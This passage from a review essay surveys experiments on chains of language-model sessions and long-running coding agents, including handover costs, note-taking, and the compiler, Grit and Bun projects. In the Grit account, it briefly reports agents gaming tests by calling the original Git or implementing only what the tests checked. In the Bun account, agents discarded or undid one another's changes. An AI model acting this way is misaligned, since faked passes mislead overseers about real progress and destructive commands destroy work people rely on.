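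Another test removed the search tool and asked the models to find one sentence in a long text. In texts of two million tokens, the same StateLM succeeded 84% of the time and Qwen3 about 2%, but Qwen3 saw only the first 128,000 tokens. This task is much easier for a note-taker than the index problem, because StateLM is given the question before it starts reading and can ignore almost all of the text.

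Small models needed training to manage their notes. With StateLM's tools and detailed instructions but no special training, Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters answered at most 30% of the questions about long documents correctly. They often exceeded the context limit. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters and a window of 256,000 tokens, used the same tools well without special training. It scored 81% on the novels and 55% on the research test.

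### Telephone experiments

Several studies have language models play a written version of the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. Only the first model sees the original text, so by the data processing inequality, each later model's output can contain no more information about the original than the text that model received.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) measured how the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts changed along chains of language models. Tendencies that were negligible in a single output accumulated over many, and could pull texts towards "attractors", states where the chain tends to settle. The effect depended on the original text, the instructions, and the type and size of the model.

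*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) mainly tested repeated translation. Longer chains distorted the content more, and adding languages or models often increased the distortion. Making the output less random and the instructions stricter reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may make the message look more stable than it otherwise would. To test this, the study repeated an earlier telephone experiment with and without that instruction, using 100 chains of 15 models for each version.

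Delethink limits such losses by showing the exact question at every turn, and the Hanoi chain limits them by voting on every new position. A mistaken partial result in a Delethink carryover is harder to catch, because the reasoning behind it may already have been deleted.

### One model or several with the same budget

Notes and resets are most useful when a task is too long for one context. When a single model can fit everything it needs in its context, dividing the work often makes the answer slightly worse. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela gave one model and several multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens. The system most like a chain had a planner that divided the question into steps, a series of workers that shared the token budget and passed on their results, and a final model that wrote the answer.

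The questions required the models to combine several facts. This table gives the average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions:

| Reasoning tokens | One model | Series of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% |

The series did better than the single model only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning under either arrangement. A debate between two models did better than the series and almost matched the single model at the largest budget.

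Tran and Kiela examined the 1,000-token results of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,175 questions. Only the single model was right on 124 of them, and only the series was right on 72. Where only the series was right, its workers considered about twice as many people, places and other possible answers as the single model. Where only the single model was right, the workers tended to drift away from the conditions in the question. In 23 of those cases, the right answer appeared in the workers' reasoning but not in the final answer.

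The series could outperform the single model when the text was badly damaged. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model did better, but at 70% the series was clearly ahead. The series also did better when they masked 70% of the tokens, but not when they deleted 70% or added irrelevant sentences. Tran and Kiela suggest that working in separate steps helps a model filter out misleading material.

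The comparison with a single model also depends on how many attempts that model gets. *PACE* reanalyses nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat one attempt by a single model, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine them, for example by voting. Against such baselines, or ones with matched resources, multi-agent systems were 4.2 points behind on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures aren't estimates for the whole field. Many of the systems were also debates rather than chains.

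According to PACE, communication can help if agents have different evidence, if an outside check can reject bad changes, or if different models make different mistakes. Having different evidence isn't enough, though. In one of its experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. After a debate they were right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One copy with all the facts was right 93% of the time. Although the messages had room for the missing facts, all five copies mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

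As in the totem-pole experiment, losing some efficiency doesn't refute Christiano, but it means developers need another reason to divide a task, such as its length or the need to check each part.

### Few tests of new ideas

The table sorts the experiments by what each step had to contribute:

| Contribution | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on a text | Telephone experiments | Small changes accumulated |
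| Apply a known rule | Towers of Hanoi | Over a million correct steps, with voting |
| Continue a line of reasoning | Delethink | Matched or beat ordinary reasoning at 24,000 tokens, but large crosswords caused trouble |
| Continue a line of reasoning | Chained calls with notes and files | Better than one call on long inputs, at about 2.5 times the cost |
| Continue a line of reasoning | StateLM | Better than ordinary models on long inputs, after training |
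| Continue a line of reasoning | Series of workers with an equal budget | Usually a few points worse than one model |
| Combine separate evidence | Debate in PACE | Agents rarely shared all they knew |
| Find a new idea | Multiplication without a supplied method, hard competition problems | Little evidence |

In Yudkowsky's example of Hessian-free optimization, the solution depends on concepts that take longer than one turn to learn. None of these experiments gave a chain a problem of that kind. Competition problems can require an idea that isn't obvious from the question, but their writers expect a good student to solve each one in minutes, with mathematics that the models can already use.

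It is also unclear how much the later turns build on earlier ones when a chain solves a hard problem. A model that succeeds on its 34th turn may have made steady progress, or it may have tried many separate approaches until one worked. Aghajohari and colleagues measured continuous reasoning but did not compare it with votes among independent attempts. Running the same number of turns, each given the question but nothing from earlier turns, would help separate the two explanations.

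## Long-running agents in use: what their handovers show

Programmers now leave AI agents to work on software for days or weeks, far longer than one context window allows. Such a project resembles a chain of assistants, except that each session also receives files that hold far more than a short message could. Engineers have published accounts of several large projects, and a few studies have measured how much information survives a handover.

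### How work passes between sessions

According to Tirmazi and colleagues, most popular coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, share one basic design. The model outputs an action, such as running a test, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context. When the context nears its limit, the program compacts it. Most sessions in everyday use end before that happens, and *TraceLab* (2026) found compaction in 9.7% of some 4,300 coding sessions. The sessions with compaction had 3.7 compactions on average, and about one in a hundred of them had 33 or more.

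An Anthropic engineering post on long-running agents describes an alternative to compaction called a context reset, which clears the context and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its apparent context limit, and compaction alone didn't fix this. Resets fixed it as long as the file contained enough for the next agent to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so Anthropic went back to compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to warn that such fixes go out of date as models improve.

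Large projects need more than one file because, as Anthropic put it in a post that VentureBeat quotes, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, lists what Anthropic's first agent prepares for later ones: a feature list, a progress file, a setup script, flags showing which features pass their tests, and a repository in Git, a program that keeps every version of the code. These have different roles in a chain:

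| What carries the work | Role in a chain |
|---|---|
| Compaction summary | Message |
| Progress or handoff file | Message if the next session reads all of it, otherwise storage |
| Code, design documents and version history | Re-readable storage that every session can add to |
| Original specification and tests | Re-readable input |
| Test results | Check on the last step |

The storage serves as Turing's paper tape, but it can grow too large to read. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex over five months. The team first put its guidance into one big instruction file, which crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines that points to design documents, plans and logs of past decisions. An agent can then read only the parts it needs, as with the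 nested lists in the simple model of progress.

### Three documented projects

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Chacon, in *Grit*, used agents to rewrite Git in the programming language Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, did the same for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. All three projects took place in 2026:

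| Project | Scale | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Nearly 2,000 sessions | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines; compiles Linux |
| Grit | Over 7,000 saved changes | 2 months, with a long pause | About $10,000–15,000 | Passes 41,715 of 42,001 tests |
| Bun | About 50 workflows, up to 64 agents at once | 11 days | About $165,000 | Passed the whole test suite; now in use |

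In the compiler project, a loop started a new session in an empty workspace whenever one ended. The agents could communicate only through shared files. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file, and if a second agent tried to claim the same task, Git made it choose another. When stuck, agents often kept a list of failed approaches. An average session wrote about 70,000 tokens and cost $10. At ten tokens a line, the finished compiler would be five times as long as a 200,000-token window, so a session with such a window could add to the program without reading all of it.

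Later sessions kept making progress for most of the project, but they stalled on the Linux kernel. In the earlier tests, each agent had a different bug to fix. Compiling the kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files while the new compiler handled a random selection. Failures could then be traced to particular files, so the agents could divide the work again.

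Near the end, new features and repairs frequently broke features that had worked. Carlini added automatic tests to stop this, but couldn't remove several of the remaining faults, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. This resembles the ceiling in the simple model. However, the cause may have been the difficulty of the remaining problems rather than the growing effort of catching up, and we can't tell which from Carlini's account.

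In mid-April, an agent working on Grit broke the program that ran the tests, and the share of passing tests seemed to collapse. Chacon took this as a sign that the parallel agents were doing more harm than good, and almost abandoned the project. In June another agent found the mistake, and the pass rate rose back to around 80%. The error had lasted for weeks, much like the faulty line in Ought's longest relay.

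Tests can also pass for the wrong reason. Some of Chacon's agents passed tests by sending commands to the original Git. Others had to support a newer format for labelling stored data, but the tests checked only that a new repository recorded the format's name, so the agents implemented little more than that.

In the Bun project, the agents began undoing one another's work within about two minutes. One agent ran a command that set unfinished changes aside, and another restored them. A third command discarded changes altogether. Sumner banned such commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. Before the translation began, Sumner and Claude had written a guide to it that all the agents could consult.

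Two separate reviewers then checked every change without seeing its author's reasoning. This made them less likely to accept a plausible mistake, so a shorter message was an advantage here. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. After the team adopted the new version, users and developers found 19 new faults, all since fixed. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) writes that "barely anyone noticed".

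### Why these projects went well

The three projects are successes that their own engineers chose to publish, and Carlini and Sumner work at Anthropic, which sells the model they used. The agents could check their progress with a large set of automated tests. Those rewriting Git and Bun could also copy the behaviour of an existing program, and those writing the compiler could compare their results with GCC's.

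People helped throughout. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Chacon got the best results by planning the order of work in detail, and had more trouble when agents just took the next test. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a more routine arrangement. Agents start work five times a day, and each run picks up whatever has changed, but Holloran reviews their proposals and decides what to merge.

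The result was more doubtful in a project where the agents had less to check their work against. Engineers at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had hundreds of agents build a web browser. Some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). The agents wrote over a million lines of code, and the browser could display real websites. But Buntz (2026) reports in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* that the browser relied partly on existing components, and that a maintainer of one of them called the browser's code "a tangle of spaghetti".

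These agents also did far more in one turn than the people in the 2018 dispute could do in ten minutes. In one session, an agent could write and test a whole feature, using programming knowledge the model already had. The projects are therefore good evidence that many sessions can build something too large for one session, but weak evidence about very small steps or very short messages.

### What it costs to take over

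In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) directly measured how much work a successor needs to catch up. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software tasks and gave the code to a successor, with or without information about the earlier work. The table shows the results when both agents were copies of the model Qwen. An "event" is one action by the agent or one result it receives.

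| What the successor received | Median events | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Code and the full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Code and a summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Code and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

The summary added only about 2,600 characters to a typical successor's first prompt, compared with about 80,000 for the log, so a short note was enough to save nearly half the work. With two other successor models, notes saved between 20% and 33% of the work. The code shows what the first agent changed, but not what it tested or why. Taking over from code alone took the most work when the first agent had just responded to a failed test.

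Notes had less effect on whether the successor solved the task, and the improvement was statistically significant for only one of the three models. In 61 of the 181 cases, the code was already correct, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases where work remained, successors finished 14% to 24% of tasks with only the code, depending on the model, and 24% to 28% with the best type of handover.

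These experiments had a single handover, whereas *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* tested chains of eight agents on 56 small games with hidden rules. Each agent played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters. For four of the six models, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent with full memory had done after four lives. For the other two, it matched the single agent after two and a half or three lives. On average, the chains learned slowly, but their scores were still rising at the end.

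The note's length was only part of the problem, since a person could write all the rules of any game in 300 characters. In another version, the next player still received 300 characters, but the agent writing the note could read the full record of every earlier life. For the two strongest models, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss on the ten games where each had lost most. A fresh agent that received the whole record instead of a note did about as well as one that had played every life itself.

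In the ordinary chain, each writer saw only one life and the previous note. If a rule took several lives to work out, no writer knew which observations to preserve for it. For the two strongest models, nearly 90% of the correct facts in one note survived to the next, but a fact missing from one note had only about a 15% chance of appearing in the next.

This is a small, measured case of Yudkowsky's worry about knowledge that takes longer than one turn to acquire. Storing the record largely solved the problem here because one agent could read all eight lives. The record of 2,000 sessions would be far too long for one agent to read, so someone would have to know which parts to look up.

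### Whether later sessions keep adding

Inherited work can also become harder to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grew over three to eight stages. A fresh session handled each stage and received only the new requirements and the existing code, without notes or access to the tests.

Between the first and last stages, the pass rate for core features fell from 65% to 36%, while the cost per stage rose 2.2 times. In 77% of runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in a few overcomplicated functions. None of the 15 models got through every stage of any problem. Asking for better code gave a cleaner first version but didn't slow the decline. Some of the fall in the pass rate may have come from harder requirements rather than from the inherited code.

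OpenAI's team saw the same kind of decline in real use. Lopopolo reports that agents copied poor patterns already in the code and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. The engineers later wrote down rules for good code and had agents regularly check for violations. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design will remain coherent over years.

Agents that restart in fresh sessions can still undo earlier work by mistake. *LoopsBench* (2026) compared four ways of keeping an agent working and found between 0.13 and 0.36 such regressions per run. A method that restarts the agent for the remaining work had 0.17, near the low end, but it resolved only 8% of tasks, compared with 24% for the best method. The methods also differ in other ways, so the restarts may not explain its poor result.

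Compaction can make agents repeat work. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), some data-analysis agents refetched information that a summary had dropped. On runs with very long prompts, compaction halved the number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

An agent that continues with the same context can get stuck on one part of a problem. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes an agent that had spent 8.2 hours reproducing an existing program. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with the original concerned the colouring of code in different languages. Only one of the 173 failing tests involved this colouring, and the agent fixed none of them in that hour. Two fresh sessions with the same code checked many more features and began passing more tests within half an hour. This was a single run, though, and on two other programs the continuing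 agent kept improving.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found a similar effect when agents repeatedly tried to improve a program. They made smaller changes as their sessions grew longer. When the researchers discarded the history and restarted the agents from the best version so far, the typical change was 40 lines, versus six when they continued. A fresh assistant can be useful because it doesn't know everything its predecessors thought, as long as it inherits their best result.

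Agents still benefit from knowing what others have tried. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) compared ways of managing an agent's history over many attempts at a problem. One method, folding, kept a short note on each attempt and let the agent retrieve the full record when needed. Folding and compaction worked about equally well for the first tenth of the run, but after that, agents using folding beat their previous best 24% more often than agents using compaction.
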